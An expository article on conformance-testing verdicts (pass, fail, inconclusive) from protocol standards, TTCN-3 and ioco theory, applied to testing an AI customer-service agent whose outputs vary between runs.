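# Pass, fail and inconclusive: conformance testing applied to AI systems whose outputs vary between runs

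## What do pass, fail and inconclusive mean in a conformance test?

Conformance testing checks whether a product meets a written specification. The manufacturer or an independent laboratory runs the product through a set of tests, compares its behaviour with what the specification requires, and gives each test a verdict. Engineers developed the method most fully for communication protocols, the rules by which computers and telephone networks exchange messages, and the verdicts pass, fail and inconclusive come from that field. The method is appealing for AI systems because their developers also write down what a system must and must not do and want to know whether it complies. But language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, so the same model may pass a test one day and fail it the next with nothing changed, and it is unclear how far to rely on either verdict.

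### A standard for testing protocols

The protocols belonged to Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of international standards meant to let equipment from different manufacturers work together. A shared specification is not enough to achieve this, because manufacturers can interpret it differently or make mistakes. According to the *Tutorial on protocol conformance testing* (1991), a guide from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), protocol standards are useless if nobody can verify that products implement them rigorously.

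ISO/IEC 9646 is an international standard in seven parts on how to write tests for OSI protocols, run them and report the results. Part 1 covers the general concepts, and its second edition is *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 1994). ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency,worked with ISO and IEC to develop a technically aligned text, Recommendation X.290 (ITU, 1995), which shares part 1's definitions of the verdicts. ITU lists the 1995 edition as in force.

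The implementation under test is the part of a system that the laboratory is judging. Only its external behaviour counts towards conformance, so the manufacturer may build the inside in any way. A specification can permit many different behaviours, and for ITU, a system conforms in a given exchange if its behaviour is one of them.

Each test begins with a test purpose, a prose statement of what the test is for, tied to one requirement or a few related ones. A typical purpose is to check that a product supports a certain value of a certain parameter. A test case turns the purpose into instructions for the tester. It starts and finishes in a stable state so that a laboratory can run it separately from other test cases, and it should specify a verdict for every outcome the tester could observe. Baumgarten's *Open Issues in Conformance Test Specification* describes the usual form as a tree in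 which the tester sends a message, and each branch is a possible reply and ends in a verdict.

A run is one execution of a test case. The test outcome is the series of events during the run, including all input to and output from the implementation at the points where the tester can control and observe them. The laboratory also keeps a conformance log, a human-readable record detailed enough for someone else to see what happened and check that each verdict follows from it. ITU treats complete logging as essential, whether people or software analyse the results.

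### The three verdicts

Under clause 6.5 of X.290, the verdict is fail if the outcome demonstrates non-conformance with a requirement that the test purpose addresses, or if it contains at least one invalid event, meaning an event that violates any requirement of the relevant specification. A single invalid event is therefore enough for a fail, even if it is unrelated to the test purpose. A pass requires an outcome that "gives evidence of conformance" to the requirements the test purpose addresses and contains no invalid events. The verdict is inconclusive when the tester can give neither a pass nor a fail.

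In this wording, a fail demonstrates nonconformance, while a pass only gives evidence of conformance. That fits the statement in the introduction to both documents that testing "detects errors rather than their absence". One observed violation shows that the implementation can violate the specification. A pass shows only that it behaved well on that occasion, and most protocols are too complex to test in every possible situation. After a full set of passes, a laboratory can therefore offer confidence, but not a guarantee, that the product has the required capabilities and behaves properly in representative exchanges.

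Hierons gives an example of an inconclusive verdict in *Verdict Functions in Testing with a Fault Domain or Test Hypotheses*. A test case tries to establish a connection over an unreliable medium and then test an operation on it, but the connection is never established. This does not indicate a failure, because an unreliable medium can lose messages even when the implementation behaves correctly. But the verdict can't be a pass either, because the operation was never tested.

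Hierons builds the example into the definitions, so that a pass means the behaviour was consistent with the specification and the run achieved its objective; inconclusive means no failure appeared but the run did not achieve its objective. These definitions are clearer than the official text. Baumgarten pointed out in 1995 that "evidence of conformance" has at least two reasonable readings. It could mean that the observations are compatible with correct behaviour, so the implementation may have conformed, or that they prove correct behaviour on that occasion. The two readings are not equivalent when the medium can lose messages, since a lost message might have been invalid.

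Baumgarten then checked how each reading affects the other verdicts. If a pass needs only compatible observations and a fail needs incompatible ones, every run either passes or fails and none can be inconclusive, which the drafters are unlikely to have intended. If a pass needs proof of correct behaviour and a fail needs proof of incorrect behaviour, all three verdicts are possible. Baumgarten recommended this second interpretation until the standard became clearer. He reported that many experts had instead tacitly taken "evidence of conformance" to mean "the test purpose is achieved", which is close to Hierons's version of a pass.

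Under the experts' reading, the verdict depends on how the test purpose is worded. Suppose a specification permits the implementation to answer with either A or B, the test purpose is to see A, and the implementation answers B. Baumgarten reported that many people would call that run inconclusive. If the purpose had been to see A or B, the same run should probably pass. He also mentioned published cases in which test-suite writers would fail an implementation for choosing B, though B was valid. He proposed giving every run two verdicts, one on whether the behaviour was valid and another on whether the run fulfilled its purpose. ETSI's *Glossary* still defines the three verdicts in nearly the same wording that he criticised, widened to cover tests of whether two products work together.

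The experts' reading is the most useful one for AI systems. It defines an inconclusive run as one that shows no violation but never exercises the test purpose. Clause 6.5 does not cover how to count such runs when there are many of them.

A test run can also end in a test case error or an abnormal termination, neither of which is a verdict. A test case error means that the test itself was wrong, either in its design or in the program that carries it out. An abnormal termination means that the test system stopped the run early for some other reason. ITU reserves both for unforeseen outcomes, which match no branch of the test case. Foreseen outcomes always receive one of the three verdicts, including inconclusive. For example, the test writer knew that the connection might not come up and wrote "inconclusive" at the end of that branch. If the tester's own computer crashes halfway through, the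 run is an abnormal termination and is not evidence about the implementation. Recording it as inconclusive would mix equipment failures with results about the implementation.

### Repeating a test

X.290 defines repeatability as repeated executions of a test case on the same implementation, under the same conditions, leading to the same verdict. Clause 6.5.3 states that credible testing requires the same result whenever a laboratory runs the test. It also states that experience shows it may not be possible to run a complete test suite twice and observe identical outcomes. Test writers and laboratories should still make every effort to keep a test case from producing different outcomes on different occasions.

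Some of the variation came from the protocols. Baumgarten separates static choices, which a manufacturer makes once while building the product, from dynamic choices, which the product makes while running. For example, a system may normally grant a request but refuse it when temporarily short of resources. The test writer has to supply a branch for each valid choice. The tester, however, is supposed to behave deterministically, so that the events so far determine its next message or verdict. Baumgarten connects this with fairness as well as repeatability, since a test that made arbitrary choices could probe one client's product more deeply than another's.

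X.290 defines repeatability as a characteristic of a test case, and by extension of a test suite. Readers may therefore naturally blame a verdict that changes between runs on a badly written test or unsteady conditions, but this inference is wrong for a product that makes random choices by design. Careful work on the test can remove variation that comes from the test, but the product's own variation will remain.

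The definition also differs slightly from clause 6.5.3, because it concerns verdicts and the clause mostly concerns outcomes. A language model may word its answer differently in every run and still earn the same verdict each time. Under ordinary sampling, it is practically impossible to get identical outcomes from such a system, though identical verdicts are achievable with difficulty.

ITU foresaw that laboratories would run a test more than once. Clause 6.5.4 says that making results comparable between laboratories requires, among other things, careful specification of the procedures for repeating a test case "before recording a verdict". The phrase implies that one recorded verdict may be based on several runs, but it does not specify how many runs there should be or what to record when their results differ. For the whole product, the laboratory writes a report that summarises the verdicts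 and the product's conformance status, but clause 6.5 contains no formula for deriving that status from a mixed set of verdicts.

The ISO/IEC and ITU texts both exclude assessment of performance, robustness and reliability from conformance testing. Reliability, in the everyday sense, is how dependably a system does what it should, which is most of what a buyer wants to know about a product that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The exclusion was reasonable for protocol software, where requirements usually concern which messages may follow which, and where an engineer could hope to trace an intermittent fault to a cause. But anyone who applies the three verdicts to AI systems is using a method that wasn't designed to measure how often something happens.

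### Verdicts in TTCN-3

Test engineers write test cases in specialized languages. The best-known descendant of the notation in ISO/IEC 9646 is TTCN-3, the Testing and Test Control Notation version 3. ETSI maintains the language and has put a new edition to a vote of its members (ETSI, 2025). *The Testing and Test Control Notation version 3* (ETSI, 2025) lists robustness and regression testing among its uses, alongside conformance testing.

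ETSI (2021) gives a verdict five possible values: pass, fail, inconc (for inconclusive), none and error. A test may involve several test components, programs that each handle one part of the exchange, and every component keeps a local verdict that starts at none. Whenever a component sets a new verdict, an overwriting rule decides whether the new value replaces the old:

| Verdict so far | New verdict: pass | New verdict: inconc | New verdict: fail |
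|---|---|---|---|
| none | pass | inconc | fail |
| pass | pass | inconc | fail |
| inconc | inconc | inconc | fail |
| fail | fail | fail | fail |

A verdict can change only to a worse one. As the components finish, the same rule merges their local verdicts into one verdict for the test case. If one component reports a pass and another reports inconc, the test case ends as inconc, and a single fail makes the test case a fail. This is X.290's invalid-event clause in executable form. Only the test system can set the value error, which signals that something went wrong in running the test, and no other value can override it. It roughly corresponds to X.290's test case error.

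The overwriting rule applies within a single execution of a test case. Each execution returns its own verdict, which is lost unless the engineer's program saves it. An engineer who runs a test case a hundred times gets a hundred verdicts and has to decide what overall conclusion to draw from them.

Even in a single run, the verdict depends partly on the test writer's judgement, as time limits show. In one worked example, ETSI sets the verdict to fail when a timer runs out before a test component has finished. ETSI's shared function library, *LibCommon_VerdictControl*, sets inconc on a timeout. If the engineer puts a time limit on the whole test case, a run that exceeds it returns error. An implementation that doesn't respond could therefore get any of these three results, depending on which timer ran out and what the test writer thought the lack of response meant.

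### Why a language model's outputs vary

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the text so far, the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula then gives token i a probability of exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where T is the temperature, a setting the developer chooses. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the model produces a token that marks the end. If a vocabulary has just two tokens, with scores 2 and 0, the higher-scoring token comes up about 98% of the time at T = 0.5, about 88% at T = 1, and about 73% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the highest-scoring token approaches 100%.

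The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. Two runs from the same starting text agree until they draw different tokens, and after that the model is continuing two different texts. Softmax gives every token some probability, however small, because the exponential function is never zero. Many systems exclude the least likely tokens by drawing only from the k most likely ones, or from the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%. The model's support is the set of outputs that still have a probability above zero. An agent is a language model connected to software tools that it can call. Some of its tokens spell out a tool call, and the tool's result is added to the text, so one unlikely draw early in a run can lead to a different series of actions.

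### A customer-service agent as the running example

An online shop might have a customer-service agent built on a language model. The agent reads a customer's message and can look up an order, call a payment tool that issues refunds, and reply. Its specification contains three requirements.

- R1: never issue a refund without looking up the order.
- R2: resolve at least 95% of eligible requests correctly.
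- R3: when the payment tool reports an error, tell the customer.

A protocol engineer would recognize the form of R1 and R3. ITU distinguishes requirements to do something from prohibitions, and mandatory requirements from conditional ones, which apply only in stated circumstances. R1 is a mandatory prohibition, and R3 is a conditional duty. Both are absolute requirements, because something must never happen or must always happen. R2 is a rate requirement, because something must happen with at least a stated probability.

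The implementation under test is the agent as the shop runs it, including the model, its instructions, its temperature and other sampling settings, and the code that passes its calls to the tools. Changing the temperature alone makes it a different implementation for testing purposes. The laboratory replaces the shop's real order database and payment system with simulated ones that it controls.

In a test case for R3, a simulated customer asks for a refund on a damaged lamp, and the laboratory has set the payment tool to report an error on the first call and work normally after that. In one run, the agent looks up the order, tries the refund, receives the error and tells the customer that the payment has not gone through, so the run passes. In another, it receives the error but writes that the money is on its way, so the run fails. In a third, it asks for a photograph of the lamp, the customer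 has none, and the conversation ends before the agent attempts a refund. This run is inconclusive because the payment tool never reported an error, so the agent had no occasion to obey or break R3. The case is much like Hierons's connection that never came up, except that the agent's own choice, rather than an unreliable medium, kept the test from achieving its purpose.

Suppose instead that the agent never looks up the order. It calls the payment tool, tells the customer about the error, tries again and issues the refund. This satisfies R3, but the run is still a fail under clause 6.5, because it contains an event that R1 forbids and any invalid event fails a test case. If a bug in the simulated payment tool made it report success on the first call, the laboratory should record a test case error. If a power cut stopped the test system mid-conversation, the result is an abnormal termination.

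The test needs a judge, which is the person, program or model that decides whether a particular message amounts to telling the customer that a refund has failed. A test writer can list the valid replies in a protocol in advance because their format is fixed, but there are too many ways to say that a refund has failed to list them all, and some are so vague that two readers would disagree about them. If the judge misreads a run, its verdict can be wrong.

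R2 does not fit the scheme, because it allows a wrong resolution in up to one eligible request in twenty, and a single run cannot show whether the agent stays within that limit. An agent whose true rate of correct resolution is 97% satisfies R2, but over a hundred independent eligible requests, its chance of at least one wrong resolution is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. If the laboratory marked each wrong resolution as a fail and applied TTCN-3's overwriting rule to the whole set of runs instead of to one test case, it would reject this conforming agent about 95% of the time.

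## How does ioco define conformance when an implementation may answer in several ways?

Under X.290, an implementation conforms in an exchange if it behaves in any of the ways the specification permits. Ioco, short for input-output conformance, defines this idea mathematically. After any series of events that the specification describes, the implementation may produce only outputs that the specification allows at that point. The computer scientist Jan Tretmans introduced ioco in *Test Generation with Inputs, Outputs and Repetitive Quiescence* (1996). Ioco is used in model-based testing, in which a program generates test cases from a formal model of the required behaviour. *Quiescence in Concert* (Brandán Briones, van den Bos and Gerhold, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for nondeterministic systems, which can respond to the same inputs in different ways.

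### Transition systems

The theory describes both the specification and the implementation as labelled transition systems. Tretmans (1996), in *Conformance testing with labelled transition systems*, defines such a system by its states, labels, transitions and initial state. A transition leads from one state to another, or back to the same one, and its label names the event. The label τ marks an internal step that an outside observer cannot see. A trace is a finite sequence of observable events that the system can go through from its initial state.

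Ioco divides observable events into inputs, which the environment starts and the system cannot refuse, and outputs, which the system starts and the environment cannot block. By convention, a question mark goes before an input and an exclamation mark before an output, always from the implementation's point of view. For the online shop's agent, inputs include a customer's message and an error returned by the payment tool. The agent's replies and tool calls are outputs.

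A tester who knows the trace so far may still not know which state the system is in, because the system may have taken an internal step or the same event may lead from one state to several others. The theory therefore works with sets of states. If s is a specification and σ is a trace, "s after σ" is the set of all states that s could be in once σ has happened.

### Quiescence

A state is quiescent if the system will produce no output from it until another input arrives. ioco treats this silence as an output, written δ. Without δ, a system that never did anything would satisfy every rule about which outputs are allowed. *Compositionality, Decompositionality and Refinement in Input/Output Conformance Testing* (2016) explains that quiescence was introduced to reject such trivial implementations.

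Observing silence doesn't change the system's state, so a trace can continue after a δ. Traces that may include δ are called suspension traces, and Straces(s) is the set of all those that s can perform. An earlier relation, ioconf, which Tretmans defined in *Test Generation with Inputs, Outputs, and Quiescence*, considers silence only at the end of a trace. Allowing silence earlier makes it possible to distinguish more systems. In the lecture slides *The ioco Theory for Model-Based Testing with Labelled Transition Systems*, Tretmans compares two drinks machines that can both give either tea or coffee after two coins. If a customer inserts one coin, waits long enough to see that nothing comes out, and then inserts another, one machine can give only coffee, while the other can still give either. The customer can therefore learn something about which state the machine had reached by observing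 the silence.

The set out(s after σ) contains every output that s can produce from at least one of the states it could be in after σ. It also contains δ if at least one of those states is quiescent.

### The definition

An implementation i conforms to a specification s, written i ioco s, if and only if

for every σ in Straces(s): out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ).

The symbol ⊆ means "is a subset of", so the specification must allow every output the implementation can produce after σ. It must also allow silence after σ if the implementation can stay silent there.

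Because the definition requires a subset rather than equality, an implementation may produce fewer outputs than the specification allows. Tretmans illustrates this for a closely related relation with a candy machine whose specification permits either liquorice or chocolate when somebody presses the button. A machine that only gives liquorice conforms. However, a machine that might give chocolate does not conform to a specification that allows only liquorice. An owner who wants both candies to be available has to specify a separate button for each.

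A conforming implementation must do at least one thing that the specification allows after any trace σ that it can perform. It either produces an output or stays silent, so out(i after σ) has at least one member, and the specification must allow every member. If the implementation cannot perform σ, out(i after σ) is empty, and the condition holds automatically because the empty set is a subset of every set.

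A specification can state a property that every permitted answer must have, instead of listing the answers. In an example from Tretmans's slides, a system that computes square roots is given a number x of at least zero and must return some y for which y² differs from x by less than 0.001. For x = 4, the answers 2, −2 and 2.0001 all qualify. This approach also suits systems that write free text, provided someone or something can check whether a reply has the property.

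### Inputs the specification leaves out

The square-root specification doesn't cover negative numbers, so an implementation may respond to one in any way, for example with an error message. This is because the definition sets conditions only "for every σ in Straces(s)". The implementation must accept every input at all times, but the specification may leave some out. If σ contains an input that the specification doesn't provide for at that point, σ is not in Straces(s), and the definition places no condition on what follows it.

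Tretmans regards this as a useful freedom. Someone who specifies that a machine gives liquorice after one press of the button may not care whether it ignores a second press, supplies more candy or shows an error. Restricting the comparison to the specification's own traces also makes testing much easier, because the tester can skip the far larger set of traces outside the specification.

This freedom is dangerous for a requirement such as R1, which forbids the agent from ever issuing a refund without looking up the order. If the shop's specification has no transition for a customer who changes the delivery address halfway through a conversation, an agent that then issues refunds without looking anything up still conforms. For R1 to apply without exception, the specification has to cover every input in every state. Where the response doesn't otherwise matter, the specification can permit every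 output except a refund before a lookup.

Partly specified inputs cause a subtler problem. Suppose that after a customer places an order, the specification could be in either of two states, and the tester can't tell which. If the order is still in the warehouse, a cancellation leads to a confirmation. If the order has left, the specification has no transition for a cancellation, and its author meant to leave the response open. The trace "order, cancel" still belongs to Straces(s), because one of the two states accepts the cancellation, and the only output allowed after it is a confirmation. Under ioco, the implementation must therefore confirm the cancellation even when the order has left.

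A variant called uioco removes such traces by counting an input as specified only if the specification accepts it in every state the specification could be in. Janssen and Tretmans (2019), in *Matching Implementations to Specifications*, also note that ioco is neither transitive nor reflexive on specifications, so a specification need not conform to itself. They find uioco simpler to work with. Tretmans called some of ioco's properties weird in the abstract of a 2019 talk, *Goodbye ioco, hello uioco*. The two relations agree whenever the trace so far determines which state the specification is in, as it does in the example below.

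### A specification with two permitted answers

Suppose the shop's policy is that a request about a damaged item must lead to either a refund or a replacement. The specification s has three states. The input ?request leads from the initial state, s0, to s1. From s1, the outputs !refund and !replacement both lead to s2, where the specification ends. A third output, !voucher, exists but appears nowhere in the specification. Only s0 and s2 are quiescent.

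| Trace σ | out(s after σ) |
|---|---|
| no events yet | {δ} |
| ?request | {!refund, !replacement} |
| ?request, !refund | {δ} |
| ?request, !replacement | {δ} |

Adding silences before the request or after the answer does not change these sets. Four example implementations all wait silently for a request, give at most one answer, and ignore any further requests. They differ only in how they respond to the first request.

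| Response to the first request | out(i after ?request) | Conforms? |
|---|---|---|
| Either a refund or a replacement | {!refund, !replacement} | Yes |
| Always a refund | {!refund} | Yes |
| A refund, a replacement or sometimes a voucher | {!refund, !replacement, !voucher} | No |
| A refund or sometimes silence | {!refund, δ} | No |

The system that gives either answer has the same outputs as the specification. The refund-only system has fewer, which ioco permits. It can never perform the trace "?request, !replacement", so there is nothing to check after that trace.

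The system that sometimes gives a voucher does not conform, because !voucher is not in out(s after ?request). This is true whether it gives a voucher to every second customer or to one in a million, since the definition depends only on which outputs are possible. A requirement about how often outputs occur needs a probabilistic extension of the theory.

When a request arrives, the sometimes-silent system can enter either a state in which it issues a refund or one in which it has no output. The second state is quiescent, so δ is in the implementation's set but not in the specification's. If the shop were willing to leave some requests unanswered, it could add a second ?request transition to the specification, from s0 to a state without outputs. The specification would then permit silence, and the same system would conform.

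Conformance also depends on what the system does after its first answer to the request. A system that issued a refund and then also sent a replacement would match the specification on the first answer, but it would not conform, because the only observation permitted after "?request, !refund" is silence.

### Generating a test case

A test case in this theory is also a transition system, in which the tester sends the implementation's inputs and receives its outputs. Tretmans requires it to be finite, so that every run ends, and deterministic, so that the tester has as much control as possible. The tester never has to choose between two inputs during a run, so all the branching in the test case's tree comes from the implementation.

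The algorithm in Tretmans's slides builds the tree from the top. It keeps a set S of the states the specification could be in after the events so far. At the start, S contains the initial state and any states reachable from it by internal steps. The algorithm then takes one of three steps and repeats this on every branch still open.

1. **Stop.** The branch ends with the verdict pass.
2. **Send an input.** The algorithm picks an input a that the specification accepts in at least one state of S. If the implementation receives it, the test case continues from S after a. The implementation might produce an output before the tester manages to send anything, so the test case also has a branch for each output. If the output is in out(S), the test case continues from the states that it leads to. Any other output ends the run with fail.
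3. **Observe.** The tester waits. An output in out(S) again leads to a continuation, and any other output to fail. One more branch, which Tretmans labels θ, covers the case in which nothing arrives. If δ is in out(S), the test case continues from the quiescent states in S. If not, silence ends the run with fail.

A branch therefore ends in fail only when the implementation has produced an output that the specification does not allow at that point, or has stayed silent where the specification requires an output. In TTCN-3, the verdict on silence depends partly on the test writer, but in ioco the specification determines it, provided the tester is sure that the implementation is silent.

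For the shop's specification, S starts as {s0}. Only the input step or the observation step is useful here, and the algorithm might choose to send ?request. If any output arrives before the request gets through, the run ends with fail, because the specification allows only silence in s0. Otherwise S becomes {s1}, and the algorithm observes. A voucher or silence leads to fail, while a refund or a replacement leads to S = {s2}. The algorithm then observes again. Any output leads to fail, and silence lets the test case continue, after which it stops with pass.

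The refund-only system and the implementation that gives either answer pass every run of this test case. The voucher system and the sometimes-silent system each fail some runs.

Whoever generates the tests can make different choices at any step. A test case that stopped as soon as a refund arrived would also be correct but would miss the system that sends a replacement afterwards. No test case generated from this specification sends a second request after the first, because neither s1 nor s2 has a transition for one. The tests therefore leave an implementation free to respond to unspecified inputs in any way.

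### Passing a run and passing a test case

Each run gets the verdict at the end of the branch it followed. Tretmans defines a separate verdict for the test case as a whole. An implementation passes a test case if every possible run of the test case against it ends in pass, and fails if at least one possible run ends in fail. It passes a test suite if it passes every test case in it.

The voucher system therefore fails the test case even if the laboratory has run it fifty times and seen fifty passes. The definition covers everything the implementation could do, including what it has not yet done. Tretmans concludes that a tester must execute each test case several times to reach a final verdict, "theoretically even infinitely many times". A finite number of passing runs alone doesn't show that a nondeterministic implementation passes the test case, and the tester needs a separate argument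 for what those runs do establish.

These test cases have only two verdicts, pass and fail. In the shop example, a run passes whether it ends in a refund or a replacement, because both answers are valid. An inconclusive verdict is possible only when a test case has a test purpose as well as the specification.

### Soundness and exhaustiveness

A test suite is sound if every conforming implementation passes it. It is exhaustive if every non-conforming implementation fails at least one of its test cases. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a suite whose test cases always end in pass is sound, and a suite with a test case that always ends in fail is exhaustive. Tretmans calls a suite complete if it is both, which means an implementation passes it exactly when it conforms.

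Every test case the algorithm generates is sound, meaning that a conforming implementation can never fail it. Throughout a test, S equals s after σ, where σ is the sequence of events so far, including silences. The algorithm continues a test only after an input that the specification accepts or an output that it allows, so σ stays in Straces(s). Suppose a run ends in fail because of some output x, which may be δ. Then x is not in out(s after σ), but it is in out(i after σ) because the implementation has just produced it. This violates the ioco condition for σ, so the implementation does not conform.

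The set of all test cases that the algorithm can generate is exhaustive. If an implementation does not conform, then by definition there is a trace σ in Straces(s) and an output x such that the implementation can produce x after σ but the specification can't. The algorithm can generate a test case that follows σ. This test case sends an input wherever σ has an input, observes wherever σ has an output or a silence, and stops with pass on any permitted branch that leaves σ. At the end of σ it observes, and the branch for x ends in fail. Since the implementation can perform σ and then x, at least one possible run of this test case fails. For the sometimes-silent system, σ is the single event ?request and x is δ, which gives the beginning of the test case described above.

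The argument shows that a failing run is possible, but not that one will occur in any given number of attempts, because the implementation may produce other permitted outputs and depart from σ every time.

The full set of test cases is exhaustive, but it is nearly always infinite. If a specification describes a shop that handles one request after another, a fault might appear only at the thousandth request, and only a test case that long can expose it. A laboratory has to run a finite selection, which is still sound because leaving out test cases can't make a conforming implementation fail, but it will usually not be exhaustive. Tretmans lists the choice of test cases as an open problem and mentions coverage measures, models of likely faults and stronger assumptions about the implementation as possible solutions. In *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco*, Simao and Petrenko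 (2014) describe another difficulty for test generation, the conflicts that arise when the tester could send an input at the same moment as the implementation could produce an output.

### The test hypothesis

The proofs are about i, a mathematical object, but the laboratory tests a running system whose internals it may not be able to see. The test hypothesis, which connects the two, is the assumption that every real implementation has a corresponding transition system that passes exactly the same test cases. Tretmans stresses that nobody needs to know this model in advance, only to assume that it exists. If it does, the real system passes the full test suite exactly when the model does, and the model passes exactly when it conforms to the specification.

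For ioco, the model must be input-enabled, meaning it accepts every input in every state. A system may ignore an input or reply with an error, but it can't prevent the tester from sending it. The shop's agent meets this condition as long as the software around it accepts customer messages at any time, including while the agent is waiting for a tool.

The tester must also be able to reset the system. By Tretmans's definition, a run begins with both the test case and the implementation in their initial states, so repeated runs are runs of the same test case only if the implementation starts afresh each time. For the agent, the laboratory has to open a new conversation, restore the simulated order database so that refunds from the previous run are no longer on record, and clear any memory the agent keeps about customers. If the company that supplies the underlying language model replaces it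 partway through testing, the runs before and after belong to two different implementations, and no single i describes both.

Tretmans notes that ioco also assumes the events in the specification correspond one to one with those of the implementation. For the agent, a sentence becomes !refund or !voucher only after the judge classifies it. The theory assumes that this classification is correct, so its soundness guarantee does not cover the judge's mistakes.

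### Time-outs

Testers cannot wait forever to confirm that a system is quiescent, or will stay silent, so they use a time-out. Tretmans warned in his early work that they must choose its length carefully to avoid observing quiescence where there is none. A time-out that is too short will fail a system that was merely slow if the specification requires an answer, and may end just before a forbidden output arrives if the specification requires silence.

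*Time for Quiescence* (Brandán Briones, Gerhold and colleagues, 2025) shows when a tester can use a timeout to conclude that a system is quiescent. It adds a clock to an ordinary transition system, and the clock returns to zero at every input, output or observed silence. Outputs must come strictly before the clock reaches a chosen limit M, and the tester concludes quiescence at exactly M. The paper proves that an implementation conforms under ioco if and only if the version with the clock conforms under a timed counterpart of ioco, and that the tests with and without the clock give identical verdicts. This guarantee depends on the system never producing an output at M or later. An agent that usually replies in three seconds but occasionally needs two minutes meets this condition only if M is longer than two minutes, so the tester has to wait at least that long each time before concluding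 that the agent is silent.

A single limit works badly for a system whose parts respond at different speeds. Brandán Briones and colleagues show that if the limit is short enough for the fast part, the tester declares the slow part silent too early, and the tests accept implementations that do not conform to the specification. A limit long enough for the slow part is sound but delays every observation of silence in the fast part. They therefore divide the outputs into channels, each with its own limit and its own δ. For the shop's agent, replies to the customer could form one channel and calls to the payment tool another. The tester could then observe that the agent has stopped calling the payment tool while it is still talking to the customer, which a single δ for the whole system cannot express.

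## When does one failing run disprove conformance, and what do passing runs prove?

Conformance under ioco covers every output an implementation could produce, so one forbidden output disproves it. If the shop's agent answers a request about a damaged item with a voucher, !voucher belongs to out(i after ?request), even if every other run ends in a refund or replacement. A passing run doesn't rule out a forbidden output in another run.

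### Prohibitions and obligations

*A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) shows that the same asymmetry holds whenever a tester can see only a system's inputs and outputs. The paper treats a requirement as the set of systems that satisfy it. A prohibition is a requirement that a system can't break by losing behaviours. For example, an agent that satisfies "never issue a voucher" will still satisfy it after it stops giving replacements. An obligation, such as "be able to issue a replacement", is a requirement that a system can't break by gaining behaviours.

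Torabi Dashti and Basin prove that a requirement is a prohibition if tests can expose every system that breaks it, and an obligation if tests can confirm every system that meets it. Only a trivial requirement, which either all systems satisfy or none do, can be both.

The proof relies on an imaginary system that can respond to any input in any way, and so could have produced anything the tester has observed. This system breaks every non-trivial prohibition, so no observations can show that such a prohibition holds. It also meets every non-trivial obligation, so no observations can show that such an obligation is broken. Both limits remain even after infinitely many tests. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, because programs have too many inputs to try. The newer result applies even to a system with only one possible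 input, because that system may still have a response it hasn't yet given.

A requirement can sound like an obligation but be a prohibition in this theory. R3, the duty to tell the customer about a payment error, is a prohibition because it rules out any conversation that contains an error and ends without the customer hearing of it. Ioco is also a prohibition, once silence counts as an output. For a real obligation, the asymmetry is reversed. One replacement proves that the agent can issue replacements, but a thousand refunds don't prove that it can't, unless the tester knows from some other source that the agent always answers the same request in the same way. Everyday software testing often assumes this kind of consistency, since the tester tries each input once and treats the answer as the only possible one.

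A requirement can also combine the two types. If the shop wants an agent that can offer both remedies and never offers a voucher, tests can expose the voucher but not the missing remedy. For some requirements, tests can't expose any violation. One example in the paper is a simple privacy rule that at least two different inputs must be able to lead to each output, so that nobody can work out the input from the output. A tester who has seen only one input lead to a certain output can't show a violation, because another input might sometimes lead to it too.

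### What the refutation takes for granted

A failing run disproves conformance only if four premises hold:

- The requirement is absolute. One wrong resolution is compatible with R2, which allows up to one in twenty.
- The judge classified the output correctly. A promise to look into a refund is not a refund.
- The output came from the implementation under test, and not from a fault in the simulated payment tool or in the program that runs the test.
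- The implementation is still the one that the laboratory is assessing. If the shop has since changed the agent's instructions, the run disproves the conformance of the old version only.

Heerink and Tretmans, in *Formal methods in conformance testing*, discuss similar premises for protocols, one of which is that the laboratory programmed its test cases correctly. To check this, the laboratory would need tests for the test cases, then tests for those tests, and so on. They accept the assumption because test cases are usually an order of magnitude simpler than the products they test. That argument is reasonable for R1, since a few lines of code can check whether a lookup came before a refund. It is much less convincing when the judge is another language model, which may be as complex as the agent.

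If all four premises hold, an agent that issues one voucher in a million conversations doesn't conform to the absolute requirement. A developer might argue that one such voucher does no harm, which may be a good reason to replace the absolute requirement with a rate requirement.

### What passing runs leave open

Heerink and Tretmans model each run as a random draw from the possible outcomes for that test case and implementation. After any finite number of runs, the laboratory knows that the outcomes it has seen are possible, but it doesn't know whether it has seen them all.

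The paper proves that if a run has any chance of failing, the probability that n independent runs all pass approaches zero as n grows. This can take many runs. If the agent issues a voucher in one run in a million, there is a 99.9% chance that a thousand runs will all pass. The laboratory would need about 693,000 runs for an even chance of seeing a voucher. Large faults can also escape a short test. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty drinks machine passes a test of its coffee button with probability 1/4 and a test of its tea button with probability 2/5, so it passes both in one attempt out of ten.

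Heerink and Tretmans also turn soundness and exhaustiveness from yes-or-no properties into scores between 0 and 1. They weight each possible implementation by how likely a developer is to build it and how good or bad it is. Repeating a sound test keeps its soundness score at 1, while its exhaustiveness score can rise. With the paper's figures for the drinks machines, running each button test once gives an exhaustiveness score of about 0.89, and running the coffee test a second time raises it to about 0.97. The score approaches 1 as the number of coffee tests grows. But the calculation requires a probability for every faulty product a developer might build, and they acknowledge that these probabilities are hard to obtain.

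### Assuming that repetition reveals everything

Many test methods avoid this difficulty by assuming that applying any input sequence k times, for a known number k, reveals every possible response. This is called the complete testing assumption or the fairness assumption. Hierons (2005), in *Applying adaptive test cases to nondeterministic implementations*, cites a 1994 paper by Luo, von Bochmann and Petrenko for it. *Effective grey-box testing with partial FSM models* (2021) still describes it as the usual assumption.

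The related "all weather conditions" assumption, which goes back to the computer scientist Robin Milner, compares whatever settles a system's choices to the weather. If there are finitely many kinds of weather and the tester can control them, the tester can repeat an experiment in each kind and see every response. A system therefore can't have more responses to an experiment than there are kinds of weather. For a language model, the weather would include the random numbers that the software uses to draw tokens. A tester who runs the model can fix these numbers but can't realistically try them all.

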